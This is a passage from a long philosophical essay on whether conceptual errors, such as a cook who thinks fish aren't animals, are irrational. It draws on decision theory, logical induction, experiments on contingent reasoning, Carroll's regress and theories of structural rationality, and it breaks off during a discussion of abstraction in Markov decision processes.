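She makes fish soup if 10*w* − 1 is greater than 6, that is, if *w* is above 0.7. At *w* = 0.8, fish soup looks worth 7 to her. If she has no doubts (*w* = 1), it looks worth 9, though it is really worth −1.

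She ranks each soup by a single number, so her preferences can't form a cycle like those of the host who kept swapping soups. Her probabilities also add up to 1. The only problem is that the second column describes a situation that can't arise, assuming that "fish are animals" is a conceptual truth.

The misinformed host, who mistakes fish stock for vegetable stock, has the same table with different headings. Her second column is the state in which the tub holds vegetable stock. If she gives that state a weight of 0.8, she reaches the same expected utilities and makes the same soup, so an observer who saw only the menu couldn't tell the two women apart.

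### Bets that lose in every possible state

Betting does seem to distinguish the two hosts. At *w* = 0.8, the fourth host would pay 8 for a bet that returns 10 if the fish soup has no animal in it. The bet returns nothing in any possible state, so she is certain to lose 8. The misinformed host would pay 8 for a bet that returns 10 if the soup from her tub has no animal in it. She loses 8 if the tub holds fish stock, but gains 2 if it holds vegetable stock.

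Lipman makes a related distinction between states that are merely false and states that are impossible. We can consistently describe a rainy day as dry, but we can't consistently describe a situation in which multiplication works as usual and 200 times 1 isn't 200. The difference also affects how easily the two hosts could be exploited, since a trader would have to look in the tub to be sure of taking the misinformed host's money but could take the fourth host's money without looking.

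But the test's result depends on which states we have already decided to count as possible. In Lipman's model, the modeller decides which sets of statements are consistent. A follower of Quine, who doubts that any statement is true just because of what its words mean, could count a fish soup with no animal in it as possible, perhaps because cod might turn out to be machines. The fourth host's loss would then no longer be certain. So the sure loss can't show that conceptual errors differ from factual ones, because the loss is sure only if we already assume that they do.

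A sure loss also doesn't show that someone is unreasonable. Suppose that a woman who hasn't calculated the 10,000th digit of √2 will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and the same for a ticket on each of the other nine digits. These prices are sensible, but nine of the ten tickets lose in every possible state, and she can avoid paying for them only by working out the digit. Similarly, Pierre would bet that Londres and London are different cities. Many philosophers agree with Kripke that a thing could not have failed to be itself. On this view, Pierre's bet loses in every possible situation, but he needs information such as a map to learn that the two names refer to the same city.

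A trader can drain the circling host's money using only that host's own preferences, whereas a trader who exploits the fourth host relies on something the fourth host doesn't believe. The fourth host's sure loss therefore reflects a real difference in what she would have to learn, but it is poor evidence that her attitudes conflict.

### Finding the states from the choices

Simply adding impossible states to the standard theory causes problems. The theory requires an agent to rank every conceivable act, and each new state multiplies the number of acts. For an agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each could be any digit, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. It is also unclear which impossible states to add. Finally, the theory requires the agent to have preferences for the case where she learns that she is in one of them. Nobody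 has sensible preferences about three envelopes on learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

Lipman's solution starts with the agent's preferences and works back to her states. He takes as given how she would rank her options after receiving each consistent set of information and thinking about it in her own way. Two sets of information are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible states. The standard theory requires her to rank her options the same way after receiving logically equivalent sets.

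Suppose someone tells the fourth host that the soup contains fish. She still wants to make it. If he tells her instead that it contains fish and an animal, she switches to leek. The two statements are equivalent because fish are animals, so her different responses show that she doesn't see this. Lipman therefore adds a state in which the soup contains fish but no animal. He includes an impossible state only if it explains a preference.

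His main theorem says when the method works. One set of information tells the agent at least as much as another if she treats the two as equivalent, or if adding the second to the first makes no difference to her. A list of states that matches the equivalences she recognises exists if and only if this relation meets two conditions:

- If A tells her at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A tells her at least as much as C.
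- A tells her at least as much as B exactly when it tells her at least as much as each item in B taken separately.

With some technical assumptions, Lipman can then describe her as maximising expected utility over the enlarged list of states.

Lipman acknowledges that both conditions exclude some ordinary ways of missing an implication. A person with ten minutes to think might have time to get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C, which violates the first condition. Another host might learn from a letter that one guest is a vegetarian and that he is coming on Saturday, yet not change Saturday's menu until someone puts the two facts together for her, which violates the second. The enlarged list of states also isn't unique, and Lipman doubts whether anyone could observe enough of a person's preferences to test the model conclusively.

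### Choices written as programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start with simple programs rather than states. Their agent chooses among programs such as "if the guests are vegetarian, make leek soup, else make fish soup". The statements that follow "if" are called tests. The agent also has a theory, a set of statements she takes to be true whatever happens. We can list every combination of answers to the tests, one per row, and cross out those her theory excludes. The fourth host's theory doesn't include "fish are animals", so she keeps the row in which the soup contains fish and no animal, and finds it no stranger than any other row.

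The central axiom, called cancellation, can be illustrated with two pairs of programs. The first pair is "leek if the guests are vegetarian, else fish" and "fish if the guests are vegetarian, else leek". The second is "leek whatever happens" and "fish whatever happens". Whoever the guests are, each pair gives one leek soup and one fish soup. So if the host likes the first conditional program at least as much as "leek whatever happens", the axiom requires her to like "fish whatever happens" at least as much as the second conditional program. Otherwise she would favour one pair over another that gives the same soups. The full axiom extends this to longer lists of programs and to agents who can't compare all their options.

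Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy this axiom if and only if she can be described as maximising expected utility, for some choice of states and consequences that fits her theory. If she can compare every pair of programs, the rows that her theory does not rule out can serve as her states.

They apply the model to a 1982 medical experiment by McNeil and others. Some people learned how many of 100 lung cancer patients were still alive at various times after surgery or radiation, and others learned how many had died. A year after surgery, for example, 68 were alive and 32 had died. Only 18% chose radiation when they saw the survival figures, but 44% did when they saw the deaths. In the model, "68 are alive" and "32 have died" are separate tests, and a person treats them alike only if her theory connects them. Her preferences can therefore satisfy cancellation and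 still change with the wording.

One limit is that many combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices. If the fourth host makes fish soup, her weight *w* might be 0.75 or 0.95, or she might not mind an animal in the soup. Blume and colleagues add that the consequences in the model need justification from outside it. Without that, an observer trying to infer a person's end from what she does could always choose consequences that make her look successful.

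The main version of the model also requires the agent to reason well. She must be indifferent between any two programs that her theory makes equivalent, but nobody knows a fast general method for deciding which rows her theory excludes. The model therefore suits the fourth host, who lacks a premise, better than the chess organiser, who has every premise he needs. Blume and colleagues also develop a version for agents who break the rules of logic.

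### How bets reveal a missed implication

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin 2020, revised 2026) proposes a direct way to find out which implications an agent misses. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays if the soup contains an animal, and someone offers to widen it so that it also pays if the soup contains fish. If she thinks that fish are animals, the wider ticket is worth no more to her, because she sees no further case in which it would pay. In general, she perceives that one statement implies another if adding the first to a ticket that already pays on the second never makes the ticket worth more to her, whatever else it covers.

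The fourth host clearly fails this test. At *w* = 0.8, a ticket that pays 10 if the fish soup contains an animal is worth 2 to her. If it also pays when the soup contains fish, it is worth 10, because she knows that the soup contains fish. She would pay 8 to widen it. The misinformed host would pay nothing, however unsure she was about the tub. This test distinguishes the two hosts better than the sure-loss test does, because it depends on what each woman takes to follow from what and doesn't need a list of possible states. It can't establish whether the implication really holds, so someone else has to judge that.

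It also works only if the agent gives the added statement some chance of being true. A host who is certain that the soup contains no fish will pay nothing to add "the soup contains fish" to her ticket, even if she thinks that fish are plants.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if an agent's preferences over bets are transitive and reflexive, there is a set of states that matches every implication she perceives. The set need not be unique, but there is always a largest one, and there is also a smallest one if she distinguishes only finitely many groups of statements. Her preferences over bets can therefore reveal her overall view of what is possible, as well as the individual implications she perceives.

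The method can distinguish between explanations of the same mistake. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin report that 85% of subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The subjects may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or they may have taken "and" to mean "or". To find out which, one could offer them a ticket that pays if Linda is a bank teller and a feminist, then ask how much they would pay to add "or a bank teller" to the condition. People who misread "bank teller" would pay something, while people who misread "and" would pay nothing.

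A 2021 working-paper version used a simpler test than the 2026 revision. An agent missed an implication if she would rather bet on a statement than on something it implies. The fourth host fails this test too, since the fish ticket is worth 10 to her and the animal ticket only 2. But the test misses some people. Suppose a diner doesn't count fish as animals and thinks a soup is much more likely to contain bacon than fish. She will prefer the animal ticket to the fish ticket, so she passes the simpler test. She would still pay to add fish to the animal ticket, so she fails the later one.

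The 2021 version also distinguishes bad logic from unusual premises. Someone who would rather bet that water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may be reasoning badly, or she may be thinking in Fahrenheit. If her bets respect every implication that holds by logic alone, the modeller can identify the largest part of the modeller's theory that she understands. On this analysis, the fourth host reasons soundly from a theory that doesn't include "fish are animals".

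Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also distinguish two ways of improving. An agent can rule out some states because she has learned what the world is like, or she can realise that one statement implies another. Standard decision theory models only the first. Suppose a host is unsure which stock is in the tub and whether fish are animals. She gives probability 0.5 to vegetable stock, 0.4 to fish stock with no animal in it, and 0.1 to fish stock with an animal in it. A guest tells her that fish are animals. If she simply discards the middle state and scales up the rest, her probability for vegetable stock rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, although she has learned nothing about the tub. She should instead move the 0.4 to fish stock with an animal in it, which keeps her probability for fish stock at 0.5. Reading the label, by contrast, does justify discarding states. So even if one sentence is enough to correct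 each host, the two sentences should change their beliefs in different ways.

### Reasonable prices for unproved sentences

The models so far describe how people miss implications, but not how confident someone ought to be about a statement she can't yet prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. In the language of arithmetic, the sentences include unsolved conjectures and claims about what a long computation will output.

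They explain the standard for good probabilities with a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which she will buy or sell the share. Her prices meet the standard if no trader who takes limited risks and works out his strategy in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from her. Polynomial time means that the time he needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

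This test is more lenient than the sure-loss test, because a reasoner can lose on many individual sentences as long as no such trader can profit without limit. If a digit of √2 is too far along for traders to calculate in time, and they can find no pattern in such digits, 10 cents is a reasonable price for a ticket on a 7, even if the digit is in fact 3. In the long run, a share in one sentence must also cost no more than a share in any sentence it implies. The fourth host's prices would break this rule, since she values a share in "the soup contains fish" at $1 and a share in "the soup contains an animal" at 20 cents.

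Some sentences can never be proved or refuted, and if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would reflect provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's shares in every world that respects "and", "or" and "not" and is consistent with what has been proved so far. An unprovable sentence can therefore have a price above zero, and the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. Some of these worlds are impossible in Hintikka's sense, because they break laws of arithmetic that nobody has proved yet.

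Logical induction shows that an agent can be uncertain about implications in a disciplined way, which removes one reason for calling everyone who misses an implication irrational. But its guarantees concern the long run, and put little constraint on how good the agent's probabilities must be on a particular Saturday. It also helps only where a proof would settle the matter. The chess organiser could improve his probabilities by calculating for longer, but the fourth host needs a new premise, because nothing she believes implies that fish are animals.

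### Missed implications in the laboratory

Experiments show that people often miss implications even when they have all the premises. The skill involved is working out what would follow if something were true, which economists call contingent reasoning. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested it with a vote. A computer draws a red or a blue ball, and the subject votes on its colour without seeing it. Two computers also vote, based on the ball's actual colour. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise votes red. The subject wins money if the majority is right.

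The best strategy is always to vote blue. The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. If the colours are equally likely and each computer votes blue on a blue ball two times in three, a subject who votes blue wins about 94% of the time, compared with about 72% for one who votes red.

Between 50% and 80% of the subjects failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Practice didn't remove the mistake, and neither did hints that their vote might be decisive, according to Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper. Most of the difficulty came from reasoning about a hypothetical event. When subjects learned before voting what the computers had done, about 70% eventually chose correctly. When the same people then had to vote without this information, only about 20% did, according to the summary in *Failures in Contingent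 Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019). They could evidently draw the conclusion once someone pointed out the case that mattered.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's 2021 version describes such a voter as a sound reasoner whose theory lacks "if my vote is decisive, the ball is blue". This fits the votes, but it makes him look too much like the fourth host, whose beliefs imply no rule about fish. The voter's missing statement does follow from the rules he has already read.

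Martínez-Marquina and colleagues asked whether the difficulty lies in having several cases to consider or in not knowing which one is real. Their subjects bid for a firm worth either 20 or 120 points to its owner, with equal probability. A bid succeeds if it is at least the owner's value, and the firm is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the owner. Bidding 20 gains 10 points if the firm is worth 20 to its owner and nothing otherwise. Bidding 120 always succeeds, but it loses 90 points on the 20-point firm and gains only 60 on the 120-point firm. A subject should therefore bid 20 unless she enjoys risk a great deal.

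A second group faced two firms, one worth 20 and the other worth 120, and submitted one bid that applied to both. The calculation is the same, but nothing is uncertain. Each group made 20 bids with varying values, then five more in which the two values were so close that the higher bid was best. Subjects counted as maximising their payoff if they bid correctly in the last five rounds of the first part and all five of the second. Of the 188 people who faced one uncertain firm, 19.5% met this standard, compared with 41.5% of the 183 who faced two certain ones.

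Risk preferences don't explain the gap, which stayed about the same after the researchers controlled for subjects' choices between lotteries with the same payoffs. Misreading the rules probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers excluded anyone who made more than two mistakes on the instructions. They also tested people who knew the value of a single firm before bidding. Uncertainty accounted for about half of the difference between that easy task and the hard one, and having to consider two values accounted for the rest.

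In their advice to future participants, subjects with two certain firms were much more likely than those facing uncertainty to mention all four outcomes, one for each combination of bid and value. When the researchers controlled for this, the performance gap between the groups shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the people facing uncertainty often didn't consider every case, even though there were only four. But most people with two certain firms also failed, so removing uncertainty is far from sufficient.

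In later experiments, reported in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa presented several classic problems in a way that directed subjects to the states where their choice mattered. They found that much of the anomalous behaviour, including overbidding in auctions, came from people choosing differently under the standard presentation. A change of presentation can therefore help people who already have the premises they need. It would do little for the fourth host, who could consider every ingredient and still approve the fish stock.

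## Is conceptual error a distinct kind of irrationality?

A guest could correct the fourth host about fish in one sentence, as could anyone correcting the misinformed host about the tub. This may suggest that each woman only lacks a true belief, and that conceptual error is ignorance of fact about an unusual subject. If so, it is no more irrational than not knowing what is in a tub.

The comparison with Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin supports the same conclusion, since she too acts rationally given a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief like his needn't be irrational either, if it is consistent with his other beliefs and he thinks he has conclusive evidence for it.

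### A failure that no further belief would repair

Some failures of reasoning can't be a matter of missing beliefs. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a Tortoise who accepts two statements from a proof in geometry but not the conclusion:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

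Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then offers D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. Months later, Achilles is still writing down steps. He has reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

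The Tortoise has all the relevant beliefs but infers nothing from them. A host, whom we can call the inert host, could fail in the same way. She agrees that the tub holds fish stock, that fish are animals, and that if both are true, the stock would put an animal in her soup. Yet she never concludes that it would, and she pours it in. If a guest added that the conclusion follows from these three claims, she would agree, but she still wouldn't draw it and would still pour in the stock.

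The fourth host is much more like another reader Carroll mentions, who accepts that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B. She would agree that if fish are animals, she shouldn't put fish stock in her soup.

A defender of the reduction to ignorance can reply that the inert host says that fish are animals but doesn't really believe it, because believing something consists partly in being ready to use it. This saves the reduction, but nobody can give her the missing belief by telling her anything. So even if both lack a belief, someone who needs to be told something still differs from someone who needs a different kind of help.

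Another reply is that the inert host may lack a belief that Richard Fumerton thinks inference requires. His *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015) holds that to be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of evidence, someone must be justified in believing both the evidence and that the evidence supports the conclusion. The host may lack the second belief. But the Tortoise has a belief of that kind, since he accepts C, and he still does not draw the conclusion.

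In *Created Already In Motion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, says the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", which is something that happens in a mind rather than data the mind stores. A mind with this dynamic adds Y to its beliefs when it already believes X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so writing more statements on it won't make it infer anything. Someone commenting on the essay objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and a third telling it to run the second. But this regress doesn't start, because the dynamic is the mind's act of inferring, not an instruction it has to follow.

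Yudkowsky adds that even a mind that draws inferences needs a further process connecting its conclusions to action. Otherwise it could conclude that it should pull a toddler off the train tracks, yet still do nothing. The irresolute host, who knows she must leave the stock out but doesn't intend to, has a fault in this step from conclusion to action.

### What the regress shows about means and ends

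Several philosophers have used a practical version of Carroll's story. Suppose someone has an end and knows the necessary means, but doesn't intend the means because she doesn't apply the means-ends requirement to her ends. Adopting the further end of meeting the requirement wouldn't help, since she wouldn't take the means to that end either.

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, used this regress against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thought her question already shows a commitment to instrumental rationality, because she is asking whether compliance would advance her ends. The regress then shows that this commitment can't be just one more end, which she could drop whenever she liked. Ralph Wedgwood replies that the sceptic can think of it as a capacity she already exercises,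 rather than as an end, and still ask why she should exercise it. This seems right, since having a capacity doesn't explain why it is worth using.

James Dreier drew a stronger conclusion. He starts from the rule that anyone who desires something and believes that an action will bring it about ought to perform that action (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). Nobody could give a reason to a person who didn't accept this rule, because telling her what would serve her desires wouldn't move her. Dreier inferred that a person must accept the rule to be open to reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. Accepting the rule can't mean adding it to her beliefs, or the regress would return. Jollimore notes that in such arguments the agent need not acknowledge the principle, as long as she is motivated to act as it requires.

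Dreier's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Even if people need a disposition to take means before they can respond to reasons, this doesn't determine which reasons they have. The comparison with belief supports this objection. If the evidence favours Z, that alone may give the Tortoise a reason to believe Z, even if he would never infer it. Similarly, the inert host may have a reason to leave out the stock, even though no guest can get her to act on it.

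Christine Korsgaard used the regress against realists, who hold that it is simply a fact that we ought to be instrumentally coherent. A sceptic can ask why she should apply this fact to her actions, and if the realist cites a further fact, she can ask the same about that one. A realist can answer that the sceptic is making a conceptual error, because anyone who asks this about normative facts in general doesn't fully understand what a normative fact is.

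Brunero (2005), in a paper on Carroll's paradox, rejects both Railton's and Dreier's arguments. He takes instrumental rationality to be a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. A commitment to combine two things can't also be part of one of them. If an agent counts it among her ends, she has a larger end, and she needs the commitment again to combine that end with its means. The regress therefore shows something about the form of the commitment, but it doesn't show that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality. This conclusion is more modest than Railton's or Dreier's, and better supported.

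Philosophers still disagree about the lesson of Carroll's regress. In *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves* (2013), Jan Willem Wieland takes up Brunero's question, rejects two existing answers and defends a third. Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, considers stopping the regress with a rule that cites itself, which would license inferring Z from A, B and the rule itself. A sceptic can reply that the Tortoise accepts this rule too, but only as a truth, not as a guide to action. Simchen doesn't think this distinction ultimately helps the sceptic. He treats a rule as a representation of behaviour that people can use for theoretical or practical purposes, and argues that on this view the sceptical problem does not arise.

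Whatever exactly the regress shows, it applies to few conceptual errors. It applies to people who know the relevant statements but can't draw the conclusion that follows from them, such as a pupil who recites "fish are animals" and "a cod is a fish" but can't say whether a cod is an animal. It doesn't apply to the fourth host, the baker who confuses baking powder with bicarbonate, or the traveller who takes one drug under two names, because each lacks a belief that they would use as soon as they had it. The cook who has never heard of gluten needs a longer explanation, but he too would act on it once he understood.

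People who miss a consequence of what they already believe are harder to classify. The chess organiser has all the premises he needs, as the Tortoise does, but he would cancel his schedule if someone took him through the arithmetic. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says he can read the word "aqueduct", know that "aqua" is Latin for water, and not notice the connection. He suspects that people often fail to infer things because they never have the relevant facts in mind at the same time. A distracted host might know that fish are animals and that the tub holds fish stock, but never put the two together because she is listening to the radio. She needs a reminder, which would not help the Tortoise.

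So the reduction to ignorance fails for the inert host but describes the fourth host fairly well. The fourth host's error still differs from a mix-up over tubs, because she would have to learn something different to correct it, and the correction would affect more of her plans. But two errors can differ in these ways without either being irrational.

### Attitudes that can't all succeed

The worked soup case counts against reducing conceptual error to inconsistent preferences, because the fourth host ranks her soups by a single number, so her preferences are never circular. The remaining suggestion is that she is structurally irrational because her attitudes clash, but whether they do depends on what counts as a clash.

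On Brunero's later account of means-ends incoherence, as Lee describes it, the fault is that at least one of the agent's attitudes is bound to miss its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this idea, on which attitudes are structurally irrational just when they can't all succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. Brunero doesn't discuss anyone like the fourth host, but one can extend the idea to her:

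1. Her intention to serve a soup with no animal in it succeeds only if the soup contains no animal.
2. Her intention to use fish stock succeeds only if the soup contains fish.
3. In every possible situation, a soup that contains fish contains an animal.
4. So in every possible situation, at least one of her intentions fails.

By this standard, she is structurally irrational. She doesn't believe the third premise, but this doesn't affect the argument, which is about what would make her intentions succeed. Her belief that fish aren't animals would count as irrational even on its own, since it is false in every possible situation.

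But by the same standard, people who seem perfectly sensible are irrational. If "my mother" simply names a particular woman, no possible situation fulfils both of Oedipus's intentions, to marry Jocasta and not to marry his mother. Hobbes would have been structurally irrational as soon as he intended to square the circle, more than two centuries before anyone proved that it was impossible. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. She can see that her beliefs can't all be true, yet many philosophers think she is rational to hold them. Bratman's video game player, who shoots at two targets knowing that she can hit only one, seems rational too. So guaranteed failure is not enough to make someone irrational.

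One could count a failure as irrational only if its logical form guarantees it, as the form of means-ends incoherence does whatever the end and means are. The form of the fourth host's intentions doesn't guarantee failure, since other intentions of that form can be carried out together, such as making a soup with no meat and putting barley in it. Under this restriction, neither she nor Oedipus is irrational, but the author of the preface still is.

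One could instead count a failure as irrational when it follows from form together with conceptual truths. The fourth host would then be irrational and Oedipus wouldn't, because no analysis of concepts reveals whom his father married. Someone who regards conceptual error as a structural fault would want this version. But it requires a boundary between conceptual truths and other truths, and Quine's challenge to drawing one is hard to meet for "fish are animals". Someone who drew the boundary slightly differently, so that it excluded this sentence, would have to call the same host rational.

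Benjamin Kiesewetter's account counts a combination of attitudes as irrational when it guarantees that the agent's reasons don't support all of them, rather than when it guarantees that she misses an aim. To show that the fourth host is irrational in this sense, one would have to show that nobody's evidence could support the belief that fish aren't animals. But if her parents, teachers and shopkeepers had all told her so, her evidence would seem to support it. One could reply that anyone who has the concept "animal" has decisive grounds for counting fish as animals, however many people deny it. That assumes that understanding a concept is enough to provide evidence, which is doubtful given Williamson's examples of competent people who reject supposed conceptual truths.

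### Attitudes she could hold knowingly

Worsnip's definition gives the opposite result, because it turns on whether attitudes are by nature unstable once the agent is conscious of them all together. Applied to the fourth host, it works as follows:

1. She brings to mind her intention to keep animals out of the soup, her belief that fish aren't animals, and her intention to use fish stock.
2. She isn't disposed to revise any of them, because the belief is exactly what makes the two intentions seem compatible.
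3. So it isn't part of the nature of these attitudes that anyone holding them is disposed to revise one.
4. So the attitudes aren't incoherent.

She could calmly announce all three to her guests. The irresolute host couldn't calmly announce that she means to serve an animal-free soup, that to do so she must intend to leave out the stock, and that she doesn't intend to leave it out. If she could, we would doubt that she meant to serve such a soup.

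Someone might object that the attitudes are unstable, because anyone with the concept "animal" is disposed to count fish as animals. But if that were so, the fourth host would lack the concept, and she would have a different end rather than incoherent attitudes.

Another objection is that awareness of one's attitudes should include awareness of what they imply. If it did, an agent who misunderstands her own concepts would revise her attitudes, but so would everyone who has overlooked a consequence of her beliefs, however hard that consequence is to prove. Full awareness in Worsnip's sense means being aware that one has the attitudes, which doesn't require fully understanding their content.

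Worsnip's definition has difficulties too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who hold contradictory beliefs and aren't disposed to revise them, because they accept a non-classical logic that tolerates some contradictions. If such people exist, the definition seems to imply that contradictory beliefs aren't incoherent, since some people can hold them in full awareness. Even so, the definition correctly distinguishes the fourth host from the irresolute host, which the guarantee of failure doesn't.

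### Which implications count

One could still object that her beliefs commit her to there being an animal in the soup. Philosophers who think rationality requires people to believe what their beliefs imply usually restrict that requirement, and the restrictions affect the hosts differently.

Mark Sainsbury's restriction is the most lenient, since it counts an inconsistency or implication only if the agent recognises it. It clears the fourth host, the distracted host and the chess organiser of incoherence. But it would be too lenient as a general rule about coherence. Brunero's Alice, who hasn't noticed that she doesn't intend to study for her test, recognises no inconsistency, yet she is incoherent. It therefore seems better to apply the restriction only to what follows from the contents of people's beliefs, not to whether they have noticed which intentions they lack.

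Broome doubts that people are irrational when only a complex proof would reveal the inconsistency. This is a weak defence of the fourth host, because getting from fish to animal takes one short step. It is a stronger defence of the chess organiser, although the proof of his inconsistency takes only a few lines, and it is hard to say how many lines make a proof complex. What is obvious also varies from person to person, and a mathematician would see the organiser's mistake at once.

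Broome avoids the clutter that Harman objects to by requiring a person to believe a consequence of her beliefs only if she cares whether it is true. Both the fourth host and the distracted host care whether there is an animal in the soup, so neither is excused on this ground. Others apply the requirement only when the person is attending to the question. That could excuse the distracted host, whose mind was on the radio.

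The fourth host has a better defence, which doesn't depend on any of these restrictions. The restrictions all concern what follows from an agent's beliefs, and "the soup contains an animal" follows logically from hers only if we add "fish are animals", which she rejects. Anyone who says she is committed to the conclusion anyway is again treating "fish are animals" as a conceptual truth that binds her whether or not she accepts it.

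The main cases come out as follows. Attitudes "can all succeed" if some possible situation makes the beliefs true and fulfils the intentions.

| Agent | What would correct the error | Can the attitudes all succeed? | Could the agent knowingly keep them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed host | Being told what is in the tub | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth host | Being told that fish are animals | No | Yes |
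| Distracted host | A reminder | No | No |
| Chess organiser | A calculation | No | Yes, until he does the calculation |
| Inert host | Learning to infer | No | Yes, if she really has them |
| Irresolute host | Resolve, or giving up the end | No | No |

### The positions that remain

None of the philosophers mentioned so far defends a position on the fourth host, so the four positions below are reconstructions from what they say about other cases.

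Someone could hold that conceptual error is a separate kind of irrationality, alongside structural and substantive irrationality. The fourth host's attitudes don't clash in Worsnip's sense, and she may have responded properly to her evidence, yet something is wrong with the way she thinks and not just with her information. This view takes her error seriously, but its defenders have to say which truths are conceptual. They also have to say that Vann McGee is irrational if he is wrong about "if", which is hard to believe. Way asks Worsnip what makes structural and substantive rationality both kinds of *rationality*, and adding a third kind makes that question more pressing. Without an answer, "conceptual irrationality" may be only a new name for being wrong about a concept.

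On a more conservative view, conceptual error is irrational when, and only when, it is a failure to respond to reasons or evidence. If the fourth host sat through biology lessons, she should have known better. A few philosophers, including Wedgwood, would also call such a failure incoherence in a broad sense, because they think responding to evidence is a way of making one's mental states fit together. The conservative view explains why the fourth host's upbringing matters so much. But it gives up the idea that conceptual error is a distinct kind of irrationality, because a host who ignored the word "cod" on the lid of the tub would be at fault in the same way. And anyone who follows Broome in reserving "rationality" for coherence will say that neither host is irrational.

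Way's remarks on deliberation complicate this view. If the fact that one can't reach Auckland without flying is a reason not to plan on getting there some other way, then the fact that fish soup can't be free of animals seems to be a reason against the fourth host's plan. But Way adds that a person who is mistaken about such a fact still has a reason relative to her mistaken belief. Relative to the fourth host's beliefs, she has no reason against using fish stock. She fails to respond to a reason only if she could have learned the relevant fact from her evidence.

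A third option is to call the fourth host's error a defect of competence, like playing the piano badly, and deny that it is irrational. Worsnip's view of criticism leaves room for this, since he thinks we can fault an action as unskilful without implying that the person ignored any reasons. It also fits how readily people forgive her, correcting her without asking what she was thinking. But the line between competence and rationality is hard to draw. The inert host is irrational if anyone is, yet she also lacks a competence, the ability to draw conclusions from what she accepts. Raz's account makes the line even harder to draw, because he treats incoherence as a sign that a person's rational capacities are working badly. If applying concepts is one of those capacities, a defect in applying them is a defect of rationality.

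The last option is that conceptual error isn't a single kind of fault. On this view, the inert host is irrational because she can't use what she believes. The fourth host is wrong about what animals are, and irrational only if she ignored evidence. Oedipus is wrong about who someone is. The chess organiser made a mistake that a little arithmetic would have revealed, and whether it was careless depends on how much time he had. The cook who relies on a faulty principle about grains of salt may not be irrational either. Raz notes that paradoxes of this kind show that a person can have inconsistent beliefs even when there is no particular one she ought to give up.

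This position seems the best supported, because each of the others is plausible about some of these people and implausible about the rest. Its drawback is that we learn very little about how to judge an agent from knowing that she has made a conceptual error. We also have to know whether she could use the right belief if she had it, what evidence she had, and whether thinking for longer would have been enough to correct the error.

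## When plans built on wrong concepts succeed

The fourth host sometimes gets what she wants, whether or not she is irrational. If the freezer holds only vegetable stock, she succeeds by luck. But if her guests eat everything and want only something hot, her success isn't luck, because her error doesn't affect whether they get what they want. Computer scientists who study planning have worked out when errors are harmless in this second way, and their results also apply to cooks like her.

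### Two stocks under one label

Suppose a cook has never learned to tell fish stock from vegetable stock. She calls both "stock", much as Fred calls both of his ants "Charley". The freezer holds many tubs of each, in equal numbers, and she takes one at random. She always gets hot soup, but she gets vegetarian soup only half the time.

The cook's concept "stock" works as an abstraction, a grouping of many situations under one label for planning. Everyone uses abstractions. *The Value of Abstraction* gives the example of a camper on the west side of a river who wants to return to her camp on the east side. She plans to cross the river and walk to the camp, without considering the angle of each leg at each step. Unlike the cook, who can't tell her stocks apart, the camper could tell one spot on the west bank from another if she had to, but this difference doesn't matter as long as neither of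 them needs the distinction.

The usual setting for the formal results is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent who acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards.

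An abstraction is then a function φ that gives each state a label. An agent who plans with φ has to do the same thing in any two states that share a label. Suppose the cook can either pour the tub she is holding or put it back and take another, which costs 0.1 in time and effort. A soup that meets her end is worth 1. Ignoring the discount, someone who could tell the stocks apart would face these values of Q\*:

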